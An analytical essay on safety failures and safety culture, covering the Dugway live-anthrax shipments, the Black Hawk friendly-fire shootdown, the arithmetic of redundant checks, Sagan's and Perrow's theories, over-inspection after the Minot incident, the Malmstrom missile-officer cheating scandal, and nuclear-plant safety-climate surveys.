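A faulty procedure is harder to diagnose when the staff who use it are also careless. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a supposedly dead anthrax sample from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Dugway supplied dead anthrax to laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. Its staff used gamma radiation to kill the spores, tested part of each batch for growth, and issued a "death certificate".

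They produced 86 batches this way between 2004 and 2015. Only 33 were left to retest, and 17 of those contained live spores. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors.

The Pentagon first ordered a 30-day scientific review. Gelman (2015), in *Review Committee Report*, reproduces the committee's questions, which included why the radiation had failed, why the tests had missed the live spores, and whether staff had followed procedures. The committee found no single root cause. According to Inside Defense, the committee concluded that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" and that the protocols were deficient in the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores, and the precautions against contamination.

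The figures support the committee. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Dugway tested only 5 per cent of each sample, the lowest share of any Pentagon laboratory. If a batch contained ten live spores scattered at random, even a test that detected every live spore in the portion tested would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. The batch would need 59 live spores before such a test had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

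The test's weakness mattered more because the radiation often failed. Dugway officials told the investigators that spores survived it 2 to 3 per cent of the time, but the investigators found that the rate was 21 per cent, according to BuzzFeed. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said that this should have alerted someone. That seems right, since safety depended mostly on the test if the radiation failed about one time in five.

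The people who wrote the protocols have a partial excuse. The Scientist's *Anthrax Sent in Error to 86 Labs* quotes the committee as saying that the scientific community as a whole lacked the technical information needed for thoroughly effective protocols. Stars and Stripes' *Live anthrax sent to labs was a massive institutional failure* reported that four Pentagon laboratories inactivated anthrax, each with its own protocol, and that only Dugway appears to have sent out live spores. This suggests that Dugway could have done better with what scientists already knew, though it also had far more opportunities to fail, as the only one of the four that produced and shipped such material on a large scale. *A Standard Method To Inactivate Bacillus anthracis Spores to Sterility*, by Cote, Buhr and colleagues, described a standard radiation method in 2018, and someone could presumably have done this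 research before 2015.

The Army then investigated who was accountable and judged the staff much more harshly. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), by a team under Major General Paul Ostrowski, described a "culture of complacency" that went back to at least 2008. Laboratory staff did not always follow the rules, and leaders played down mishaps or blamed them on outsiders. Some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the documents behind the death certificates. The team also took its own samples at Dugway and found contamination outside the sealed working areas. It named twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable: five leaders, four people with oversight duties and three technicians. The Army later reprimanded Brigadier General William King, a former commander of Dugway, according to Army Times' *Army reprimands general over anthrax debacle*.

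Ostrowski's team went to the laboratory to gather evidence on conduct, so its account of how people behaved deserves more weight than the committee's cautious wording, "appear to have followed". Yet the team found that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments. Because of the gaps in the science, it could not say that better conduct would have prevented them.

Whether the procedures were at fault depends largely on how the live spores got into the samples. If they survived the radiation and the test missed them, even a scrupulous technician would have shipped them. If they got in afterwards, from a dirty surface or from equipment that staff used for both live and dead anthrax, carelessness matters much more. Ostrowski's team also raised the possibility that damaged spores repaired themselves after passing the test. Nobody established which of these happened to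 which batch.

In National Geographic (2016), the physician Amesh Adalja called the Pentagon's review appropriately thorough, while the biologist Richard Ebright wanted a criminal investigation. The manipulated documents partly support Ebright, because falsifying a safety record is serious misconduct whether or not it caused a particular shipment. But they don't show that the protocol would have worked if the people using it had been honest.

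### Ambiguous procedures

The federal rule behind the Dugway shipments was also defective. It required a laboratory to register with the CDC if it had even one viable anthrax spore, but not if it had only "non-viable" anthrax. As the U.S. Army pointed out, the only way to guarantee that a batch contains no live spores is to test all of it, which uses it up. In practice, "non-viable" could mean either that a batch had no live spores or that a test had found none. Dugway's 17 bad batches had passed their tests but still contained live spores.

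Ostrowski's team recommended that regulators define the term and consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. Ebright had objected that every shipment provided a seed stock. This is a serious argument against the exemption, because a recipient could grow a harmless quantity into a dangerous one, but it is not a reason to avoid defining the term more clearly.

The CDC incident also involved an ambiguous instruction. The laboratory's procedure for DNA required staff to hold the test plates for anthrax for "24-48 hours", so they complied whether they waited 24 hours or 48. The colleague who supplied the *Brucella* method recommended 48 hours, but the scientist understood otherwise from a telephone conversation and waited 24. The word "verify" in the Minot checklists was similarly ambiguous.

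Managers can easily check an instruction for ambiguous wording before an accident by giving it to several competent people who have not discussed it and watching what each of them does. If they do different things, disciplining whoever happens to have an accident will not help the next reader understand the instruction.

### Practical drift: the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying members of an international force that protected the Kurdish population. An AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to control all the air traffic in the area. Military and civilian investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit.

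The organisational scholar Scott Snook (2002), in *Friendly Fire*, attributed the shootdown to practical drift. Under the standing orders, fighters had to search the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. Army helicopters often went in earlier, because their passengers had people to meet on the ground and waiting for the fighters wasted flying time. Aircraft were also supposed to change radio frequency when they entered the zone, but the AWACS controllers let helicopters stay on the frequency for aircraft in transit. Every aircraft carried a transponder, which answers radar signals with a code that marks the aircraft as friendly. The helicopter crews used the same code everywhere, although the zone had its own, and nobody had corrected them.

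These habits caused no harm for a long time. The helicopters flew low and slow among the mountains, below the faster fighters, and on most days the two groups had little to do with each other. But the fighter pilots had not adapted in the same way and still expected to be the first to enter the zone, as the orders required. On 14 April they found two unexpected helicopters on their radar, received no satisfactory answer from the transponders, and had no radio contact with the crews. They flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-made type. The lead pilot asked the second pilot to confirm what he had seen, took an ambiguous reply as agreement, and gave the order to attack.

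According to Snook, such a gap develops because people write detailed rules to coordinate units for the day when every unit depends closely on every other. On ordinary days the units hardly depend on each other, and the rules seem excessive. Each unit therefore adjusts its work to suit its own task, and because nothing bad happens, the adjustment seems safe. Meanwhile, each unit assumes that the others are still following the original rules. When the units suddenly do depend on each other again, none of them knows that this assumption is false.

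When a danger comes from the combination of different units' practices, a unit can't easily discover it by examining its own work. An officer who checked only the helicopters would have seen crews saving time on a routine flight, and one who checked only the fighters would have seen pilots relying on a written order. To find the danger, someone would have had to follow a single flight through every unit that dealt with it.

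*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) defines practical drift as an "unintentional" adaptation. That is accurate about the overall result, but not about every step. An Army crew knew when it was taking off before the fighters, but nobody intended the resulting gap between the Army's practice and the fighter pilots' expectations.

Snook's account convincingly explains why the helicopters and the fighters were in the same place without knowing about each other. It explains less about the last few minutes, when not everything people did was a reasonable adaptation. lemonodor's *Dysfunction* (2003), a blog post about a later analysis of the accident, lists rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots among the factors and quotes a description of the pilots' radio calls as possibly the poorest ever in a combat intercept. Such calls are hard to describe as sensible local practice.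 The post also cites an Air Combat Command official who knew of more than 130 mistakes, but this is weaker evidence because the count depends on how finely events are divided.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation. This puts more responsibility on commanders than Snook's theory does. If drift is normal when people adapt rules to their work, commanders should expect it, look for it, and either enforce the rule or change it for everyone at once. Letting helicopters enter early could have been safe if someone had told the fighter pilots.

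### The arithmetic of repeated checks

The obvious response to an accident of this kind is to add another check. The extra check helps less if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose four people inspect a shipment one after another, and each misses 5 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same error is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

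or one in 160,000. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each person's misses come from a cause that affects everyone, such as a wrong label that they all read. The chance of a shared miss is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The other 90 per cent of misses are still independent, so they add only 0.045^4, or about 0.000004. The total is about 0.005, or one in 200, which is some 800 times higher than before.

| Number of checks | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if 10% of misses share a cause |
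|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,200,000 | 1 in 200 |

When the checks can all fail for the same reason, the second check is well worth having, the third helps a little, and the rest add almost nothing. Adding more checkers cannot bring the risk below one in 200, because they will all read the same wrong label.

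Making the checks different is much better than adding checkers. If each checker misses 5 per cent of errors, two who share only 1 per cent of their misses will both miss an error about once in 340 times (0.0005 + 0.0495^2 ≈ 0.003), so they are safer than four or even forty who share 10 per cent. For a tube of supposedly dead anthrax, one person could read the label and the other could try to grow something from the contents.

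The 10 per cent figure is invented, and organisations rarely know their own. To measure it, they would need many cases in which several checks failed together, which a well-run organisation will not have. But the risk is so sensitive to this figure that nobody should quote one in 160,000 without evidence that the checks are independent.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an extra check can do harm, although in this arithmetic it is useless at worst. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways in which redundancy, the use of spare components or people in case one fails, can backfire.

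An added component can itself cause everything to fail. Sagan's example, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft that can fly on one engine. A spare engine helps if the others stop, but it may also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures do this. If each engine also has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given flight, which is unrealistically high but simplifies the sums, an aircraft crashes 1 per cent of the time with one engine, about 0.8 per cent with two and about 1.2 per cent with three. Three engines are therefore more dangerous than one. Boeing made a similar calculation, with realistic figures, when it chose two engines for the 777. A guard who works for the terrorists is the equivalent of an exploding engine.

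Safety equipment can itself cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011).

People also rely on each other. Unlike a spare engine, a second inspector knows about the first and may take less care as a result. Sagan calls this "social shirking". Donald Norman, who studies how people use technology, gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's *Genesis* spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, which is plausible,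 although one crash can't prove it.

The last of Sagan's mechanisms is that people who feel safer take greater risks. He applied it to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its rockets. The night before the launch, managers at Thiokol, which made the rockets, at first supported a delay, but all four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring as a backup. None of them considered that the cold would affect both rings. On Sagan's reading, the backup encouraged them to launch in conditions they would otherwise have avoided, and the cold then made both rings fail. Others put more weight on pressure to launch or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, on NASA's gradual acceptance of abnormal results as normal.

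Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a simple, generic security system that keeps adding guards. Common causes did make security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common cause. These results support Sagan less than they may appear to, because the modelled organisation hires more guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them, so infiltrators multiply almost by assumption. Managers could avoid much of that by hiring supervisors along with the guards.

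Several specialists also thought that Sagan had gone too far. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of their replies, Yellman thought he had overemphasised the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted that guards are redundant in the engineering sense, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. The Minot flight partly supports the critics, since one more check, at Barksdale, found what the earlier ones had missed. Sagan showed that an extra safeguard can do harm, though not that most do, and that risk is a reason to examine each one before adding it.

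### Would following the rules have helped?

After an accident, people who defend a procedure often say it would have worked if staff had followed it. Before accepting this, an investigator should ask whether staff could have followed it with the time and equipment they had, and whether doing so would have prevented the accident. The claim is sometimes true, as at Minot, where looking through each missile's window would have stopped the flight.

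The reply fails completely for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the packers followed an instruction that was wrong. At the CDC, the scientist could easily have waited 48 hours instead of 24, but the CDC doubted that this would have helped. The acid had damaged the bacteria, and traces of it on the plates could have slowed their growth. Anthrax appeared on the plate sometime between the second day and the eighth, so another day might or might not have revealed it.

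In the Black Hawk case, whether the procedures were at fault depends on which broken rule is considered. If the helicopters had waited for the fighters to search the zone, the fighter pilots would not have met them as unknown aircraft on their way in, and the shootdown probably would not have happened. Changing radio frequency, as another rule required, might have achieved little, because the fighters were using a jam-resistant mode that the helicopters' radios could not receive. An investigator who wrote only that the crews had broken the rules would miss this difference, and might recommend stricter radio discipline when the crews needed compatible radios.

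Procedures can fail because staff don't have time to follow them. At Dugway, the U.S. Army found that staff cuts had given the remaining people additional duties, that critical processes had suffered, and that managers had not put enough resources into quality control. If an eight-hour shift contains nine hours of mandatory checks, staff will skip some every day, however conscientious they are. Managers can check whether the required work fits into a shift by timing it under ordinary conditions, with the usual number of people and interruptions.

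Norman goes further and argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safety rule that stops them from doing their work. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. Similarly, CDC staff habitually followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards, and after the anthrax incident the missing records made it harder to work out who had been exposed.

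When a whole workforce breaks a rule, the rule needs examining. It may still be a good one, because people also skip quick, useful checks out of boredom, especially when the checks have found nothing for years. A rule that takes one minute to follow and would have prevented the accident is worth enforcing even if everybody dislikes it.

Some precautions work whether or not people follow procedures. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or by shaping connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. The CDC laboratory could have developed its method on a harmless strain of anthrax, because its machine could not distinguish between strains of the same species. The missing filter, the short wait and the stuck door would then have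 put nobody at risk.

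## Can culture cause or prevent accidents?

Working with a harmless strain of bacteria protects laboratory staff whatever their habits, but most other safeguards work only if people use them, even when nobody is watching and nothing has gone wrong for years. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people do.

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that nuclear plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly approved procedures, according to Morrow, Koves and Barnes in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). The advisers later put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. The idea is older than the term, since an official inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania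 had found that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems".

Investigators have since blamed weak safety culture for a refinery explosion in Texas, a subway collision in Washington and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, among others. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Academies, 2014) concluded that the lack of a strong safety culture had contributed to that accident, though its committee had no instructions to study culture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on safety culture in 2011. *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014) mocked the policy for praising positive cultures without requiring plant owners to have one.

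Culture can affect accidents only indirectly, and Morrow and colleagues describe one way it could. Employees learn from their organisation how much safety matters, what their colleagues regard as normal, and whether they can do a job safely despite competing demands. These beliefs affect how often they take shortcuts, and each shortcut weakens a defence. On this account, culture changes the odds of an accident, which makes it hard to prove or disprove that it caused any particular one.

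### How an anomaly becomes normal

Diane Vaughan used the *Challenger* launch to show how a culture can come to accept a known danger. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

NASA's engineers designed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would never reach the rubber O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. The engineers investigated, worked out how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal the joint, and judged the damage acceptable. Erosion on later flights mostly stayed within this limit, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When something worse happened, they analysed that too and accepted it. By January 1986 they had recorded many damaged rings, but every shuttle had returned safely.

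Practical drift, as in the Black Hawk case, is a departure from the written rules. At NASA, by contrast, the engineers mostly followed the rules. They reported the erosion, and managers discussed it at formal reviews before each flight. The standard itself changed, so a check for compliance would have found little wrong.

The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew before the *Challenger* accident were weak evidence that it was safe. If every flight had carried an independent 12 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of such a run would still have been about 5 per cent (0.88^24). The flights were even weaker evidence about *Challenger*'s last launch, because none had launched in weather as cold. NASA later made a similar mistake with insulating foam that kept hitting the shuttle during launch. It had come to treat the foam as a maintenance problem by the time a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*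 in 2003.

Hindsight makes Vaughan's explanation look tidier than it is. Engineers accept anomalies all the time, and most never hurt anyone. To distinguish learning from normalisation, it helps to ask whether the engineers understand why the anomaly occurs and whether they have set a limit in advance that would make them stop. If they raise the limit each time a result exceeds it, it doesn't protect anyone. Something similar may have happened with the bomber crews' spot checks at Barksdale, since looking at one missile was enough on every flight that really carried dummies.

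### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that a better culture could remove the danger from some technologies. In his normal accident theory, which he developed after Three Mile Island, two properties make a system dangerous. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot recognise at the time. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both will sooner or later have an accident that starts with a small fault, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

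High reliability theory offers more hope. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley spent many hours watching people work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at nuclear plants, where accidents were much rarer than the hazards would suggest. They found constant training and a habit of looking for small failures before they grew. They also found deliberate duplication, such as having at least three people on a carrier control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft. In a crisis, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even the most junior sailor could call off a landing. Karl Weick later developed these observations into a general account of how people in such organisations think together.

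Both schools consider a strong safety organisation and active managers necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, according to *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, 2004), a report for the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. Even with these in place, Perrow expects a catastrophe eventually, while the Berkeley group saw no reason to assume one.

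The evidence does not settle whether culture can cause or prevent accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems and manufacturing among the least. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would guarantee that his theory fit the industries he built it on.

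Perrow can fairly reply that a nuclear weapons system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has a better than even chance of getting through 60 years without one (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). The absence of a catastrophe so far rules out a high annual risk, but his argument does not require the risk to be high.

The Berkeley studies have a different weakness. The researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, so they couldn't tell whether the habits they saw were the reason, since organisations with poor records might have had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues also suspect that design explains much of the safety. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so somebody can usually correct a mistake before it spreads. The aircraft carriers were training in peacetime, when a captain could easily cancel flying in bad weather. Both had relatively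 stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. An organisation whose technology changes every few months can copy the training and the duplicate checks, but its staff can't understand the technology as thoroughly.

### Sagan's near-accidents

About a decade before he warned about extra guards, Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, which looked like a strong case for high reliability. He found a series of near-accidents that outsiders had not known about, although he had expected the archives to show a well-run system. He published the findings in *The Limits of Safety* in 1993.

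On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it gave the signal for war. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons and were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them.

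In another case, a safeguard created a new way to get a false warning. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Bombers flew over Thule partly to monitor its early-warning radar, so that headquarters could tell a broken radar from a Soviet attack. If the aircraft had hit the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as it would have in an attack.

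In *Limits of safety*, Sagan summarises three reasons why organisations with nuclear weapons can't be fully safe. Extra safety devices produce hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and people's narrow interests limit what the organisation learns from its mistakes. The third matters most for the argument about culture, because high reliability theory relies on people reporting small failures, but those who know most about a failure often have the most to lose from reporting it.

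La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a position nobody held. The Berkeley group had described how certain organisations managed dangerous work unusually well, and had never claimed that any organisation could be free of accidents. The correction is fair, but it leaves a much weaker theory, because an account that allows for some accidents in even the best organisations is hard to test against a list of near misses.

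Near misses are ambiguous. Leveson and colleagues note that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences held. Looking at what stopped each one helps to distinguish the two. A planned safeguard that works as intended is evidence of a robust system, while a man driving onto a runway to stop aircraft is mostly evidence of luck and quick thinking. The discovery at Barksdale falls somewhere in between, because an ordinary check found the warheads, but only after they had crossed the country.

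### Reliable is not the same as safe

Leveson and colleagues object to a more basic assumption that both theories share, which is that accidents happen because something fails, and that there would be none if every part and person worked reliably. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either one without the other.

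NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though, according to Leveson and colleagues, every component worked. The spacecraft's legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded during the descent. As specified, the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the loss. The waste drum accident in New Mexico was a human version of the same problem, since the packers reliably followed an instruction to use the wrong absorbent.

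Safety and reliability can conflict. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if it landed its aircraft slowly, only in perfect weather and only with its best pilots, but it would then be an unreliable warship. Anyone who praises a culture of reliability should therefore say what the organisation does reliably. Before the *Columbia* accident, a screensaver sent to shuttle staff encouraged them to meet the schedule reliably by counting down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

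This distinction also limits the advice to defer to the person on the spot. A junior sailor can safely call off a landing because he can only choose to return to a safe state, and there is usually nothing else in the sky nearby. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from another runway, which has led to near misses. Staff can safely use their own judgement when stopping is harmless, but otherwise they need to know what the rest of the system is doing.

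### Too much inspection after Minot

The Air Force tried to rebuild its nuclear culture after the Minot flight, largely through inspections. General Welch told senators in February 2008 that the scope of existing inspections was "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. When his task force went back in 2010, it found that inspections had become excessive.

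In the *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011), a Defense Science Board task force thought that the extra attention had restored discipline and that the risk of another unauthorised transfer was "near zero". But the inspections had continued after the emergency was over. In 2009 Minot had only 65 days, including weekends and holidays, without special effort for inspections, exercises or visits. In the first eight months of 2010 it had 25. In Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors sometimes examined a unit of fewer than 150 people.

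This level of inspection harmed safety as well as morale. The same people had to prepare for each inspection, sit through it and correct any problems found, and the next one often began before they had finished. Inspections also interfered with B-52 maintenance. Nearly 48 per cent of the senior sergeants who specialised in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them.

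The Air Force had come to screen staff more strictly than the Department of Defense required. The department required commanders to make sure there was no reasonable doubt about a person's reliability, but in practice the Air Force tried to remove all doubt. If a base doctor referred someone to a clinic off the base, the Air Force automatically suspended that person from nuclear duties until the medical staff had cleared them. It was not unusual for a unit to have a tenth of its people suspended, many for reasons like this, and the others worked longer shifts to cover for them. The task force observed that the Air Force was accepting the risk of mistakes by exhausted guards to avoid the risk that something disabling would happen during a dental filling.

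Technicians had also stopped trusting their own judgement, or had lost permission to use it. When they found a scratch that their manuals didn't mention on a warhead component, they had to put the part back into storage and write to the engineers. One squadron did this 55 times between May and August 2010. The engineers decided the part was fit for use in 52 of those cases, and a crew had lost a day's work each time.

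The task force asked for more exact written instructions, because differing interpretations of "verify" had contributed to the Minot flight, and it saw little room for improvisation with nuclear weapons. High reliability theorists, by contrast, tend to regard rules as an obstacle to expertise. The task force objected instead to layers of checking that now uncovered few problems. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, agreed that the inspections had gone too far, but regretted that the task force hadn't described in detail how the units' proficiency had changed. Without that detail, readers have to take the task force's word that the early inspections helped and the later ones did not.

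### Cheating at Malmstrom

The task force had warned that so much inspection was producing an unrealistic "zero-risk mindset". Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which has 150 nuclear missiles, were soon cheating in response to similar pressure.

Missile launch officers took a monthly proficiency test with a pass mark of 90 per cent. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said at a press briefing (Defense Department, 2014) that some commanders had decided promotions based on the scores alone. Crews therefore felt they had to score 100 per cent every time.

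Suppose a test has 30 questions and a well-prepared officer has a 97 per cent chance of answering each one correctly. The officer will pass about 99 per cent of the time but get a perfect score only about 40 per cent of the time (0.97^30). The chance of perfect scores on all twelve monthly tests in a year is about one in 58,000. If most of a squadron gets perfect scores month after month, its officers are extraordinary, the test is very easy or somebody is helping them.

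The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident, when investigators looking into illegal drugs searched the phones of three missile officers from Malmstrom and found test material. They traced the cheating from November 2011 to November 2013, mostly through text messages and pictures. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran Global Strike Command, said that the evidence supported the allegations in 79 of the 88 cases his investigators reviewed. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 28 of these officers had both sent and received answers, four had only sent them, nine had asked for answers and received them, 30 had received test information, three had asked but received nothing, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

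Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. The Air Force's retest of its missile crews gives this some support. According to Edwards AFB, 97 of the first 100 officers passed, which matched the historical average. This suggests that ignorance was not the main reason for cheating, although the 100 came from the whole force and not only from the cheats, so the figure doesn't show what the cheats knew.

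A monthly test is useful because it shows commanders what officers don't yet know, and sharing answers hid this from them. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept officers from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. The investigators also found that leaders had pressed for high scores while "tacitly condoning" help for colleagues who might fall short, according to their report, which the Washington Examiner quoted in *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. A young officer could reasonably have found it hard to tell this help from cheating.

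Individuals can explain only part of the cheating. Four officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were at the centre of the exchanges, according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014), and Breaking Defense reported that three of them were also under investigation for drug use. Without them the cheating might have been much smaller. But the first 100 people retested made up about a fifth of all missile crew members, which implies a force of about 500 at three bases. If the bases were of similar size, close to half of Malmstrom's crews were involved in the cheating and the silence about it. The four officers' dishonesty doesn't explain why so many colleagues wanted the answers and nobody reported it.

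The other two missile bases are the best available test of the cultural explanation. Wilson said that the obsession with perfection affected all three bases, yet investigators found cheating only at Malmstrom. Perhaps the librarians made the difference, or perhaps the investigators missed cheating elsewhere. When a reporter asked whether anyone had directly questioned officers at the other bases about cheating, Wilson answered that investigators had put specific questions to focus groups, and that he had asked every crew member to report anything that might disqualify them from nuclear duty. Crew members who believed that a single error could end their careers had little reason to report anything disqualifying.

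The commander of the missile wing resigned and the Air Force removed nine leaders below him. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reported that the investigation found fault far up the chain of command, but that nobody outside the wing was punished.

Welch's task force made another round of visits to the nuclear forces between August and December 2012, while the cheating was going on. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013) described the force as "professional, disciplined, committed", but complained about a zeal for perfection and a screening programme that accepted only flawless records. These experienced visitors noticed the pressure that Wilson later blamed, but not that some officers were responding to it by cheating.

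### Can anyone measure culture beforehand?

Cultural explanations of accidents can easily become circular. If investigators infer from skipped checks that a base had a weak culture, they can't then use that culture to explain the skipped checks. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the accident, preferably from before it. In the Minot case, such evidence included a surprise test that a handling crew had failed in June and panels' warnings of declining attention since 1995.

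Researchers usually look for such evidence with questionnaires that measure "safety climate", meaning what employees say about safety at one moment, which may not reflect the organisation's deeper habits. The study by Morrow and colleagues is one of the largest of the nuclear industry. In the summer of 2010 they invited 6,333 workers at American nuclear plants to take part and got 2,876 usable replies from 63 sites, 97 per cent of all such sites in the country. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale of one to seven. The researchers then compared each site's average score with its record for that year and the next.

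A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with proportionately fewer problems, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Problem at the plant | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
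| Complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Output lost through unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is very probably real, but it is moderate, since the significant correlations imply that survey scores account for 7 to 21 per cent of the differences between plants. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 63 sites, so a measured correlation of −0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.13 to −0.57.

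Some of the details are less stable than the overall pattern. In 2010, plants whose workers rated their training more highly had markedly fewer unplanned shutdowns (−0.46), but a year later the correlation had almost vanished (−0.09). When Morrow and colleagues fitted all nine parts of the survey together, they explained between 23 and 52 per cent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. However, nine variables will explain a good deal of the variation among 63 sites by chance. The usual statistical correction for this lowers the share for unplanned shutdowns from 24 to 12 per cent.

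The study also can't show whether safety culture affects a plant's performance or the reverse. Workers at a plant that keeps shutting down unexpectedly may well conclude that its managers don't care about safety. The 2011 figures help a little, because they come after the survey, but a plant with problems one year often has them the next. Morrow and colleagues say that their results don't establish a cause. This restraint counts in their favour, because two of them worked for the nuclear regulator and the third for the industry's safety institute, and both organisations were already committed to the idea of safety culture.

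Studies in other industries give similar figures. Morrow and colleagues cite one review that found an average correlation of −0.39 between safety climate and safety outcomes across six studies, and another that found −0.24 with injury rates across eleven. A third found a stronger link in six studies that measured climate before the accidents (0.35) than in 25 that measured it afterwards (0.22), which is some evidence that poor climate comes first. Safety climate correlates more strongly with how safely employees say they behave (0.43 to 0.61), but the same people usually supply both figures, and someone who likes their employer may answer both sets of questions generously.

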